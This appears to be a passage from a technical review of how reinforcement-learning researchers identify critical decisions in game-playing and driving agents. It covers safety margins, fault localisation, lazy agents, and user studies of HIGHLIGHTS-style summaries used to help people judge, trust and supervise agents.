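For each combination of game and agent, Grushin and colleagues collected 1,000 data tuples, one from each of 1,000 episodes. Each tuple contains the proxy value at one moment and the estimated true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They picked half the moments at random and the other half to cover the proxy's range evenly, because most moments have low proxy values and a purely random sample would contain few high ones. Collecting the data took about a week on one desktop computer.

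The paper describes the relationship between the proxy and true criticality as noisy and weak. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action did little harm unless the proxy was above 5, and even at the highest proxy values, many moments had a true criticality of about zero. After 16 random actions, the loss was noticeable even at proxy values as low as 1.

In Pong, the relationship for the A3C agent did not even rise steadily. With four random actions, moments with a proxy value between 4 and 8 were more critical than the network's output suggested. The agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a maximum of 21, so near-perfect play was again weak evidence about the size of its action-value differences.

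In Pong, 16 random actions in a row often did more harm to the APE-X agent than 32. Grushin and colleagues found that the agent could remain "confused" after it regained control and lose a second point, and that in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. True criticality includes such failures to recover, but a person looking at the position of the ball would not predict them.

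Some of the mismatch would remain even if the APE-X values were perfect, because state importance uses only the worst action, while true criticality averages over all of them. This is why states B and C swap places in the earlier four-state example. State importance also doesn't depend on n. A weak correlation is therefore evidence against using state importance to predict the harm from random actions, but it doesn't by itself show that the learned values are wrong.

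### Safety margins

Grushin and colleagues turn the noisy proxy into a number that a supervisor can use. A user first chooses a tolerance ζ, the largest expected loss of reward that is acceptable. The safety margin is then the largest n for which

c(t,n′;π) ≤ ζ for every n′ from 0 to n

If one random action reduces the reward by 0.1, two reduce it by 0.3, three reduce it by 0.9 and ζ is 0.5, the margin is 2. The condition covers every smaller n′ because a longer disruption can reduce the reward less than a shorter one, as happened with the Pong agent.

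To estimate margins quickly, they use the 1,000 tuples to find, for each proxy value and each n, the level of true criticality that 95% of similar moments stay below. They then adjust the limits so that none falls as the proxy rises, and store the resulting margins in a table. A running agent only has to compute its proxy and look up the margin. False positives hardly affect the table, but false negatives raise the limits, which makes some safe moments look dangerous.

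The 95% is a share of moments and the tolerance applies to the average loss, so a large loss is still possible on a particular occasion. If one random action in 50 loses 20 points and the rest lose nothing, the expected loss is 0.4, which is within a tolerance of 0.5.

When they checked the limits on 200 tuples kept out of the calculation, the limits held 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the game, the agent and n. The check is rough because only about 35 to 51 tuples effectively contribute to the limit at a given proxy value. They estimate that true coverage could be 8 to 10 percentage points below 95%. They also discarded the 5% of tuples with the highest proxy values, where the data were sparse, and never sampled from the last 32 steps of an episode, so the table is least reliable at the moments when a supervisor would most want to use it.

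Grushin and colleagues next tested whether margins shrink before the agent loses. Over 100 episodes of Beamrider, they recorded the average margin shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed.

| Time | APE-X, ζ = 0.5 | A3C, ζ = 0.5 | APE-X, ζ = 1 | A3C, ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step before destruction | 0.00 | 0.53 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| 2 steps before | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 4 steps before | 0.99 | 0.82 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
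| Average over the episode | 0.97 | 3.09 | 4.72 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were far below average at all three points, but the APE-X agent's fell only at the last moment. Four steps before destruction, the APE-X agent's margins were almost the same as at any other time, so they were almost useless as a warning.

The paper's headline result, that the lowest 5% of safety margins contain 47% of the agent's losses, is for A3C, whose proxy uses log probabilities. The figure is 22% for APE-X, the only agent in the study whose proxy uses action values. Both are well above the 5% expected by chance, but a supervisor who watched APE-X only during its top 5% of proxy values would have missed 78% of its losses. The two agents also learned in different ways and play differently, so the comparison doesn't show that log probabilities are generally the better proxy.

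Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the A3C agent's losses. They base this figure on the proxy one step before destruction, but no supervisor took part, and nobody tested whether a different action at that point would have saved the ship.

The definition of true criticality also has a weakness that shows up when the agent loses. If the agent's own action is about to destroy its ship, a random action may do no worse, so the true criticality is low or even negative. The proxy can still be high if the network has learned that the choice matters in similar situations that it handles better. The definition counts this as a false positive, even though the high proxy value is useful.

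### Replacing the low-ranked decisions

The replacements themselves can also produce a ranking of decisions. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) adapts a debugging technique called spectrum-based fault localisation. Programmers run many tests and note which lines of code each test executes. A line that runs mostly in failing tests probably contains the bug.

Pouget and colleagues test an agent's decisions as if they were lines of code. They run the agent many times, and in each run it takes a default action, such as repeating its previous action, in a randomly selected set of states. Each run passes or fails depending on, for example, whether the reward exceeds a chosen level. A decision ranks high if runs tend to pass when the agent makes it and fail when the default replaces it.

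For example, suppose 50 runs pass and 50 fail, and that in one state the agent kept its own action in 40 of the passing runs and 10 of the failing ones. The Tarantula formula, one of four that they combine, compares the two shares:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

A decision that makes no difference would score about 0.5. The method needs no action values or probabilities, and it can rank the decisions of any agent that someone can run and interrupt.

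To test the ranking, the researchers let the agent make its own decisions only in the highest-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. If the ranking had put important decisions near the bottom, the score would have dropped. In Pong, the agent recovered 90% of its original score with its own decisions in 21% of the states, which made up 42% of its steps. With a random ranking, it needed 79% of the states to recover the same share.

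The share of states can make the results look better than they are, because an agent may spend most of its time in a few states. In Demon Attack, 20% of the states recovered 90% of the score, but they accounted for 98% of the steps. In six of the 23 Atari games, the recovered score never reached 90%, and in 13 of the other 17 the agent still made its own decisions on more than 80% of its steps. Pouget and colleagues attribute the failures to how they group similar screens into one state. When they described Breakout by the positions of the ball and paddle instead of a shrunken image, the share of steps fell from 54% to 41%.

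These results show that the ranking beats chance, but not that it beats a ranking by value differences, because the study compared it only with random order and frequency of visits.

### Making the agent pay to act

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, build the replacement into the training. They give the agent one extra action, which hands the decision to a default policy, and charge a penalty η whenever the agent chooses for itself. The best strategy is to take control only when

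max Q(s,a) − (average Q(s,a) under the default policy) > η

The left-hand side is called the lazy-gap. With a uniformly random default, it has the same form as best minus mean, but its action values include expected future penalties. The penalty η is a threshold in units of reward. If it is larger than every lazy-gap under the default policy, the agent never takes control.

With a random default, the trained agent seemed to take control at sensible times. In Breakout, it took control just before the ball reached the paddle. In Bowling, it aimed the ball and then left the default in control while the ball rolled. Its score also tests for false negatives, since the agent acts at random wherever it treats the choice as unimportant. In Gravitar, it scored almost as much as an ordinary DQN while in control less than 10% of the time, and in Zaxxon it reached 80% of DQN's score with less than 30%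 control. However, Jacq and colleagues averaged only three training runs per setting, and they chose games that are hard to explore, where matching DQN may be a modest achievement.

The lazy-gap was compared with two ordinary value differences, the action gap and state importance, in a maze where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The lazy-gap was high only where the agent picked up the key, passed through a doorway or reached the treasure. The action gap was about equally high along the whole of the best route. State importance mostly reflected closeness to the treasure, much as it favours states near the goal in the corridor. The comparison was made by looking at maps of these values, and the lost reward was not measured.

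The main limitation for explanation is that the penalty changes the agent. A lazy agent's choices show which decisions matter when acting is penalized and later moves may be random, so they don't show how an existing agent trained without the penalty makes its decisions.

### Predicting the result from a recording

Another group of methods aims to identify the moments in an episode that best predict its final reward. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues train a separate model to do this. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), one network encodes each state, and a second, recurrent network combines these encodings with the agent's actions into a running summary of the episode. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its predictions on estimated similarities between episodes, then predicts the reward from these summaries. The explanation is a set of influential time steps. *A Survey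 of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reproduces one for a lost game of Pong, with a coloured bar that marks how much each moment contributed to the defeat.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) also does without the actions. Its Deep State Identifier needs only video frames and the final return. One network learns to predict the return. A second network, the detector, gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to keep the weights small overall, while the weighted frames still predict the return and the frames with their weights reversed predict it badly.

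In a grid world where the agent needs a key to reach its goal, the detector gave moments around opening a door a score of about 81 when the agent had the key and 67 when it did not. Its agreement with human labels, measured by F1 score, was 80% when it was trained with all three aims and 69% with the first aim alone.

A moment can predict the result even when the agent's action can no longer change it, as when the ball has already passed the paddle in Pong. Guo et al. and Liu et al. therefore also tested their methods by replacing the agent's actions at the selected moments. Liu et al. report that replacing actions at 30 moments in Pong lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points when the moments were selected with EDGE, 78 with the Deep State Identifier, and 20 to 30 with four older methods.

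Those numbers look less impressive when compared with the effect of random attacks. Liu and colleagues' recorded Pong episodes are 200 steps long, so 30 moments make up 15% of an episode. When they attacked 30 random moments in games played by agents not used to train their detector, win rates fell by 50 to 63 points, more than any of the four older methods achieved on the original agent. Because the agents differ, the two experiments can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a large drop means little without a random baseline for the same agent.

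A detector trained on recordings of one agent did worse than chance on unseen agents, lowering their win rates by only 31 to 40 points. Training on several agents increased the drop to between 77 and 85 points. The single-agent detector had apparently learned which moments mattered in that agent's games, not in Pong generally. These attacks target only the highest-scoring moments, so none would reveal an important moment that received a low score.

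### Adjustments to the value-based measure

Several proposals keep the action values but combine them differently. A 2020 paper by Karino and co-authors uses the variance of the action values during training, so that an agent mostly takes the best action it knows in high-variance states and explores elsewhere. They report faster learning in a grid world with cliffs and in two harder tasks. This shows that variance is useful for learning, but not that it predicts how much reward a wrong action loses.

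Grushin and colleagues give an example in which the variance rises but a random choice loses less reward. If an agent has 21 actions and its choice earns 100 while the other 20 each earn −100, the variance is about 1,814, and a random choice among all 21 loses about 190 on average. If the actions instead earn −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100, the variance doubles to about 3,667, but a random choice loses only 100 on average. Variance is lower when nearly all the alternatives are equally bad than when the outcomes are spread evenly across a wide range.

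IQVA (2024) also considers how often the agent visits each state. If frequently visited states get more weight, the result is closer to the total harm that a recurring fault would do over an episode. But a rare emergency could then rank below a routine choice that matters only slightly, so a supervisor who wants to be called in emergencies would need the unweighted difference.

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole episodes instead of single states. They multiply each step's state importance by a second term and average the products over the episode. After trying several candidates for that term, they settled on a measure of closeness to the goal:

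importance = [max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)] × |V(s) / V(final state)|

They applied this to episodes recorded throughout training, which include good and bad play. In Lunar Lander, the five top-ranked episodes earned an average of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The top five by state importance alone earned 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the average lengths were nearly the same, at 68.8 and 70.0 steps.

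The Lunar Lander result shows that the goal term helps to find successful episodes, which is unsurprising because state values are supposed to be high when the agent is doing well. The result isn't evidence that the new measure finds critical decisions more accurately. The goal term can even make the measure miss such decisions, since it gives little weight to a state with a value near zero where one action would avert a crash.

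The formula also gives strange results when rewards are negative. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point at every step before the goal, so a correct state value is far below zero at the start and close to zero near the end. This makes the ratio largest when the agent is furthest from the goal.

Clifford and colleagues also replaced actions, forcing a different action at each step of one episode in turn and letting the agent continue from there. In Acrobot, every alternative to the episode chosen with the new measure took longer, while some alternatives to the episode chosen by state importance were shorter. But before this test, they picked the episode with the best outcome from among the top-ranked ones. An episode selected for its good result will tend to beat its alternatives whether or not the measure of importance is good.

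### Giving better actions instead of worse ones

In Torrey and Taylor's advice experiments, a teacher replaces the student's actions with better ones instead of worse ones, and the experimenters measure how much faster the student learns. Because the teacher can give only limited advice, the experiments test whether state importance identifies moments when advice helps more.

They compared importance advising with other rules for using the same advice budget, such as giving all the advice at the start. In both Pac-Man and Mountain Car, the same amount of advice had different effects on learning depending on when the teacher gave it. Under one rule, called mistake correcting, the teacher sees what the student is about to do and intervenes only if the state is important and the student has chosen wrongly, because advice is wasted on a student who would have made the right move anyway.

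The same distinction applies to supervising a trained agent. State importance measures how much reward a mistake would lose, but not how likely the agent is to make one, and the expected loss depends on both. If a mistake loses 10 points and the agent makes it once in 1,000 attempts, the expected loss is 0.01 points per attempt. A mistake that loses 1 point but happens once in 10 attempts has an expected loss of 0.1 points.

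### Choosing the replacement action

How much a decision seems to matter depends on which action replaces it. Suppose a robot on a narrow bridge can take four actions. The true action values are 1.00 for going forward, 0.98 for going forward slowly, 0.50 for stopping and −1.00 for turning right, off the bridge. The robot goes forward.

| Replacement | Expected loss | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
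| Second-best action | 0.02 | Whether the agent's exact choice mattered |
| Random action | 0.63 | The average harm from a blind fault |
| Worst action | 2.00 | The most harm that one wrong action can do |
| Repeat the previous action, after going forward | 0.00 | Whether the agent had to change what it was doing |
| Repeat the previous action, after turning right onto the bridge | 2.00 | Whether the agent had to change what it was doing |

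When the default is to repeat the previous action, the test can give 0 or 2 in the same position, depending on what the robot did just before. This explains why turns ranked high and steps along a straight path ranked low in Pouget and colleagues' grid world. Walking straight past a hazard may be vital, but it ranks low because the default would have done the same.

The expected loss from a random replacement depends on the list of actions. If the designer added four more buttons that all move the robot forward, the expected loss from a random press would fall from 0.63 to about 0.32, although the bridge would be no safer.

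The worst action is hard to identify. Most experiments use the action that the agent ranks last, which may not be a bad one. Grushin and colleagues chose random actions partly to avoid relying on errors in the agent's ranking. Korkmaz's robustly trained agents did make such errors, losing less reward from their lowest-ranked action than from their second-ranked one. Trying every action in rollouts would identify the true worst action, but the computation required grows with the number of actions.

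Researchers can choose a simple or a skilled default policy, and Jacq and colleagues explain how the choice changes the conclusion. If a lazy agent leaves a decision to a random default, the decision is probably unimportant. A decision is probably important if the default usually plays the best action and the agent still accepts the penalty for taking control, because even an occasional mistake there would lose more reward than the penalty takes away.

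## Studies of whether value differences help people understand an agent

People don't have time to watch everything an agent does, and most of it is routine. Value differences can be used to choose which moments to show them. To test whether this helps people understand an agent, researchers have shown them short selections of its behaviour and asked which of two agents is better, what an agent's goal is, or when they would take over from it.

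In most of these studies, participants never see the action values. The values determine which scenes they watch. Errors in the values can therefore make the selection uninformative or unrepresentative, but each scene still accurately shows what the agent did.

### Summaries of an agent's play

HIGHLIGHTS assembles its summary while the agent plays. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, the agent plays 50 games, and the program works through these steps:

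1. At each state, calculate state importance, the best action value minus the worst.
2. Start a new clip if the summary has fewer than five, or if this state is more important than the least important one in the summary. In the second case, delete the clip of the least important state.
3. Fill the clip with 40 consecutive states, ten of which come after the important one, so that viewers can see what led to the decision and what followed.
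4. Wait 50 states before considering another, which stops the clips from overlapping.

The wait can make the program miss a very important moment that comes soon after a less important one, though a similar moment may occur in another game.

A bigger problem is repetition. If the five most important states are all narrow escapes from ghosts, viewers see much the same scene five times. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state's clip if the new one is more important. Suppose a summary includes an escape with an importance of 300 and a power pellet with an importance of 100, the lowest in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet with a new escape that has an importance of 250, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would keep the pellet because it compares the new escape only with the more important one already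 included.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. Each person compared all three pairs of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, randomly chosen clips, and the first clips of the agent's play.

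The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If, for example, 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that about 78% did with HIGHLIGHTS.

The larger ratio is partly due to how misleading the first clips were. Viewers often described the best agent's opening moves as risky and expected it to lose. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over them for only one pair of agents, those trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes.

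The second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair of agents, with an odds ratio of 3.06. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had an odds ratio of 5.15 against random clips. It did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes (odds ratio 4.2). Many participants explained their choice in that pair by mentioning a clip in which a ghost ate the weaker agent.

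The clip led them to the right answer, but a single death among five clips doesn't show how often an agent dies. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also include how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give one event too much weight.

People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment, people judged the 400- and 2,000-episode agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy over random clips without affecting confidence. For the easiest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did, with no significant gain in accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers cannot tell what a short summary has left out.

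The HIGHLIGHTS paper notes that its measure is sensitive to the number of actions. It also notes that the measure may miss situations a person would find important when the agent is weak, because it selects clips using the agent's own values. This may be why participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best agent, although the weaker agents also had fewer skills to show.

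### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang and colleagues asked people to decide, as a supervisor might, whether to take control from an agent in a given situation. They proposed that a person who has seen how the agent acts in the states it treats as critical can leave those situations to the agent and step in elsewhere. They used best minus mean to find critical states in trained agents because it had proved more reliable than policy entropy.

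Huang and colleagues' first study used Pong and did not involve a trained agent. They assembled five sets of critical states by hand so that they could introduce one error at a time. One set was correct, one left out a critical state (a false negative), two included a state where the choice hardly mattered (a false positive), and one had a wrong action in a critical state. Five groups of participants each saw one set, while a sixth saw no states and learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. The 72 participants, an average of 12 per group, then rated their trust and said whether they would take control in each of six states.

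A wrong action sharply lowered trust, willingness to use the agent and belief that it could manage without help. The false positives and false negatives had no significant effect on any of these ratings. People in those groups took control somewhat more often in the two states that were actually critical, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

A missing state, or false negative, is harder to notice than a wrong action visible on the screen, because viewers must remember a situation that should be in the set and realize that its absence means something. The omission matters most when the agent does not know how to handle that situation. Even when the set of examples was correct, almost half of the people who saw it still took control in a critical state.

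The main study used two driving agents trained with soft actor-critic, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed at almost the same rate, once every 700 time steps for the better agent and once every 640 for the worse one, but the worse agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. To choose which states to show participants, Huang and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 steps, took the 10% of states with the largest value differences, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical state from each group. They compared these with ten random states and with a one-minute video, using 20 participants for each.

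Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not make this distinction. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

This is good evidence that critical states can reveal a difference between agents that their crash rates don't show. However, the test combined seven driving situations, so it couldn't distinguish people who intervened slightly more often in all of them from people who intervened more only where the worse agent fails. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take control of either agent than people in the other groups. That extra trust could be dangerous with the worse agent, which fails in at least two of the seven situations.

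Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about an agent that performs well but has the wrong critical states. They suspect that people shouldn't trust it, because it will probably fail in situations outside its training. The fixed-schedule agent in the cliff maze is a reason for caution, because it still scored well after the deadly gap had faded from its map. Rejecting every agent with odd critical states would therefore mean rejecting some that play well. None of these studies tested whether such agents fail more often in new situations.

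### Adding saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to DQN agents that played the Atari version of Pac-Man, which has nine actions instead of four. Ranking states by the best action value minus the worst did not work well there, as Amir and Amir had feared for large numbers of actions. Some of the actions overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often move Pac-Man the same way. Two of the three agents also clearly avoided certain actions, whose values may have been arbitrarily low because the agents had hardly tried them. Huber and colleagues therefore switched to the action gap, the best value minus the second best.

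Overlapping actions are a problem for the action gap too, as with the extra fire button in Pong. If "left" and "up-left" both lead to the only escape from a ghost, the summary can include the escape only if the network's value estimate for one of them is too low. The study shows that a selection based on the gap can help, but it does not show that the gap is the best choice, because Huber and colleagues did not compare the two measures on participants.

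The three agents had different goals. One learned from the ordinary game score, one received rewards only for eating power pellets, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or randomly chosen ones, with or without saliency maps.

When asked to choose the agent that scored more points, people were right 70% of the time with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 54% with random clips. Guessing would give 50%. With saliency maps added to both kinds of clips, the figures were 71% and 65%, and the difference was no longer significant. The maps seemed to help a little with random clips (p = 0.062) and not at all with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

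Participants also described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups made better choices, with or without maps. The maps did not improve these choices, but people who saw them with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV wrote slightly more accurate descriptions (p = 0.088), mostly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

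Few participants mentioned the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some viewers misread widely scattered highlights as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent had not yet learned what to look at. Checks on the method also showed that the maps changed little with the action they were supposed to explain, so they could show roughly where the agent was looking but not why it preferred one action to another.

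### Adding reward bars

Reward decomposition, which splits each action value by type of reward, gives viewers more explicit information than a heat map. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed the parts as coloured bars beside a still image of the scene. They ran one study with driving agents (127 participants after screening) and another with Pac-Man agents (159 participants). In each study, some people saw scenes selected by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw randomly sampled scenes, which mostly show common situations. Half the groups saw still images with bars, and half saw video without bars.

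For every pair of rewards, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, participants judged which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. The bars improved their answers in both studies. The HIGHLIGHTS scenes on their own helped only in Pac-Man, perhaps because the driving agents had fewer distinct ways to behave. Across all the agents, participants who saw bars did about equally well whether the scenes were HIGHLIGHTS or random ones.

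The choice of scenes seemed to matter more when two of an agent's priorities were close. The table shows the share of correct answers for two such agents: a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pellets.

| What participants saw | Speeding up or changing lanes | Blue ghosts or normal pellets |
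|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. No group did better than that in the Pac-Man case, so the best explanation only stopped people from being misled. These two cases were also picked from many, and the confidence intervals are wide.

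The bars had an advantage in this task because people could read the answer almost directly from them. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In the Pac-Man study, they also determined each agent's true priorities partly from its action values, which are the numbers the bars display. Agreement with the answer key therefore shows that people understood the bars, but it isn't independent evidence that the bars showed the agents' priorities correctly.

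The numbers are also open to doubt because Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, which calculates each component as if the agent will later pursue that reward alone. The agents chose the action with the highest total, so the bars show what went into the choice. But the height of a bar may not match the reward the agent goes on to collect, as with the agent at the two doors. A participant could correctly learn what an agent prefers and still be wrong about what will happen next.

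Satisfaction did not follow accuracy here either. People did better with bars than with video summaries, but they were no more satisfied or confident.

### Showing two courses of action

Separate summaries of two agents can be hard to compare because, if both agents are good, they may treat the same states as important and act identically in them. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, instead look for states in which two agents would choose different actions. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent play and checks what the other would do. When the choices differ, the program lets the second agent play from that point for a fixed number of steps, records the result, and returns to the first agent's game. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed, because the agent in control determines which situations come up.

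This can produce thousands of disagreements, many of them trivial, such as overtaking on the left or on the right. To rank them, Amitai and Amir compare the states that the two agents reach:

importance = |V(state reached by agent 1) − V(state reached by agent 2)|

Here V is the sum of both agents' estimates, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents value the first state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the second at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If each agent gives 0.9 to the state it reached and 0.3 to the other's, both sums are 1.2 and the importance is zero. The ranking therefore favours disagreements where both agents value the same state more highly, and ranks low those where each agent prefers the state it reached.

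The ranking still depends on learned values, and the rescaling makes it sensitive to a single bad estimate. If an agent's values run from 0 to 10, a difference of 5 becomes 0.5. If the agent also has one wrong value of −90, for an action it has hardly tried, the same difference becomes 0.05.

In the first experiment, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. The best agent averaged about 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS, for all three pairs. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group did badly even when one agent scored twice as much as the other. Their comments suggest that the cause was a single clip in which the best agent hopped back and forth between logs and looked indecisive.

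The improvement may come from showing the agents side by side rather than from the ranking. DISAGREEMENTS put both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS gave each agent a separate video. The experiment had no group that saw randomly chosen disagreements, so it did not measure how much the ranking adds to the side-by-side view.

In the second experiment, 45 people judged which of two driving agents gave more weight to, for example, speed or distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents, mainly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane. The methods did not differ significantly for the other pair. Participants' confidence and satisfaction were similar for both methods in both experiments.

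*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) adapted the idea to a single agent. Its "contrastive highlights" show what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then returned to its usual policy. Viewers see the consequences of the deviation that the action gap measures as a number.

However, the program does not rank the scenes by the action gap. It uses the difference in estimated value between the states that the two paths reach after k steps. If the values are exact, the gap is

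expected difference in rewards during the k steps + γ^k × expected difference in value afterwards

and the ranking ignores the first part. Leave discounting aside and suppose one path earns 10 points along the way and ends in a state worth 50, while the other earns nothing yet and ends in a state worth 60. The paths are equally good, but the scene gets a score of 10. If the second path had lost the 10 points for good and also ended in a state worth 50, the score would be zero.

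Two studies, with 90 and 50 participants, tested contrastive highlights and reward decomposition on the same task of working out an agent's priorities. In both, people did better with the two methods together than with either one alone. Confidence and satisfaction again did not differ significantly. The studies did not test ordinary HIGHLIGHTS, so they don't show whether seeing the alternative path helps more than seeing another well-chosen clip of the agent's real behaviour.

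### Choosing scenes by other criteria

Large value differences tend to occur at moments of danger or opportunity. A person who wants to know what an agent normally does, or where it needs more training, may learn more from other scenes. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) select scenes by how often the agent visits a state, how certain it is about what to do, how the estimated value changes from one state to the next, and which sequences lead through a challenge to a goal. The method requires little more than the agent's value estimates and counts of the states, actions and transitions it has experienced.

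In one user study, people watched videos of video-game agents that differed in goals and perception, with the scenes in each video chosen by particular criteria. Different criteria suited different agents. Scenes of only good or only bad play led people to expect too much or too little of an agent. A mixture of frequently and rarely visited states gave a correct impression of an agent's general ability, and short sequences in which the agent overcame a challenge and reached its goal gave an accurate picture of its strategy.

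This fits the mistakes viewers made in the other studies. The risky opening in Pac-Man and the hopping frog were both real behaviour, but people generalised from them to the whole agent. When viewers see only five clips, the right mix depends on what they have to decide. A supervisor who must step in during emergencies needs to see emergencies, while someone choosing between two agents also needs to know how often emergencies happen.

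### Whether people learned why an agent acts

Viewers can answer most of the questions in these studies by watching what the agent does. One participant noticed that Pac-Man would go to a power pellet, eat it and turn round, and correctly concluded that eating power pellets was a goal of this agent. That conclusion doesn't explain how the agent recognises a pellet, or show whether a difference in action values made it turn round. Sequeira and Gervasio say that their summaries are not explanations, though people can use them to interpret an agent's behaviour.

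Huber and colleagues came closest to asking people for an agent's reasons, by having them name the objects that mattered to it. But they had no way to establish how the agents actually reasoned, so two of the researchers who trained the agents wrote the answer key from the agents' rewards and what they believed the agents relied on. For the agent rewarded only for power pellets, "power pellet" counted as correct. Yet the saliency maps suggested that the agents paid little direct attention to their goals, so an object that an agent was rewarded for in training may not be what its network responds to at a given moment.

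Predicting an agent's next action is a harder test of understanding, and Amir and Amir suggested it for future work. None of the experiments above that used value differences to choose scenes included it. Huber and colleagues describe studies in which other teams asked people to predict actions from summaries designed to let an observer reconstruct the agent's policy. People predicted better when the summaries matched the way they generalised from examples, which varied with the context. Huber and colleagues also report that, in earlier work, saliency maps did not clearly help people predict the actions of game-playing agents.

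A prediction test can also show whether someone understands why an agent acts as it does or only knows what it usually does. Someone who has often seen Pac-Man turn left at a certain corner can predict another left turn without knowing the reason. If the experimenters then move the ghost that was supposedly the reason, only a person who understands the ghost's role should know whether Pac-Man will still turn left.

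Another experiment could test whether clips need to be chosen using the agent's own values to help viewers understand it. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance estimates of several agents, to compensate for weak agents whose estimates are inaccurate. The experiment could choose an agent's clips using only the values of a different, better-trained agent. If people understood the first agent as well from these clips as from clips chosen using its own values, the benefit would come from seeing it in important situations, whether or not its own value differences had identified them.

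## Whether the differences reflect how the agent decides

A DQN agent and an actor-critic agent may both press "up" in the same Pong rally, and both may value "up" at 0.80 and "down" at −0.90. The DQN agent chooses by comparing those values, while the actor-critic agent's actor chooses without using them. Someone who sees only the values and the chosen action could not tell the two agents apart.

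### Three ways to read a value difference

On the judgement reading, action values are the agent's own assessment of its options. DQN is the strongest case for this view because it chooses actions only by comparing these values. The agent also learns the values from the rewards it receives, not from an observer's theory about the agent.

If action values are read as forecasts of reward, they can be correct without affecting the agent's choices. A Pong program could follow one hand-written rule, to move towards the ball, without computing any action values. A researcher could still record thousands of its games, sometimes pressing a different button, and train a separate network to predict the reward that follows each press. When the ball is just above the paddle, that network would correctly predict much more reward for "up" than for "down". Its value differences would agree with rollouts,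 even though the program never used them to choose a move.

On the intervention reading, a value is part of the decision only if changing it changes what the agent does. The argument for this reading is that ordinary play cannot show whether an agent uses the values. DQN and the hand-written program both press the button with the highest value, however many games are recorded. But if someone changes the value of "down" to 0.90, DQN presses "down", while the same change in the separate network has no effect on the hand-written program.

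All three readings are true of DQN's outputs, because the values predict reward, the program compares them, and changing them can change the action. In other agents, one reading can be true while another is false, and the intervention reading is then the hardest to apply. A network that outputs only actions has no labelled values to change, so researchers first have to find something inside it that works like a value, and then change that without changing anything else.

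### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

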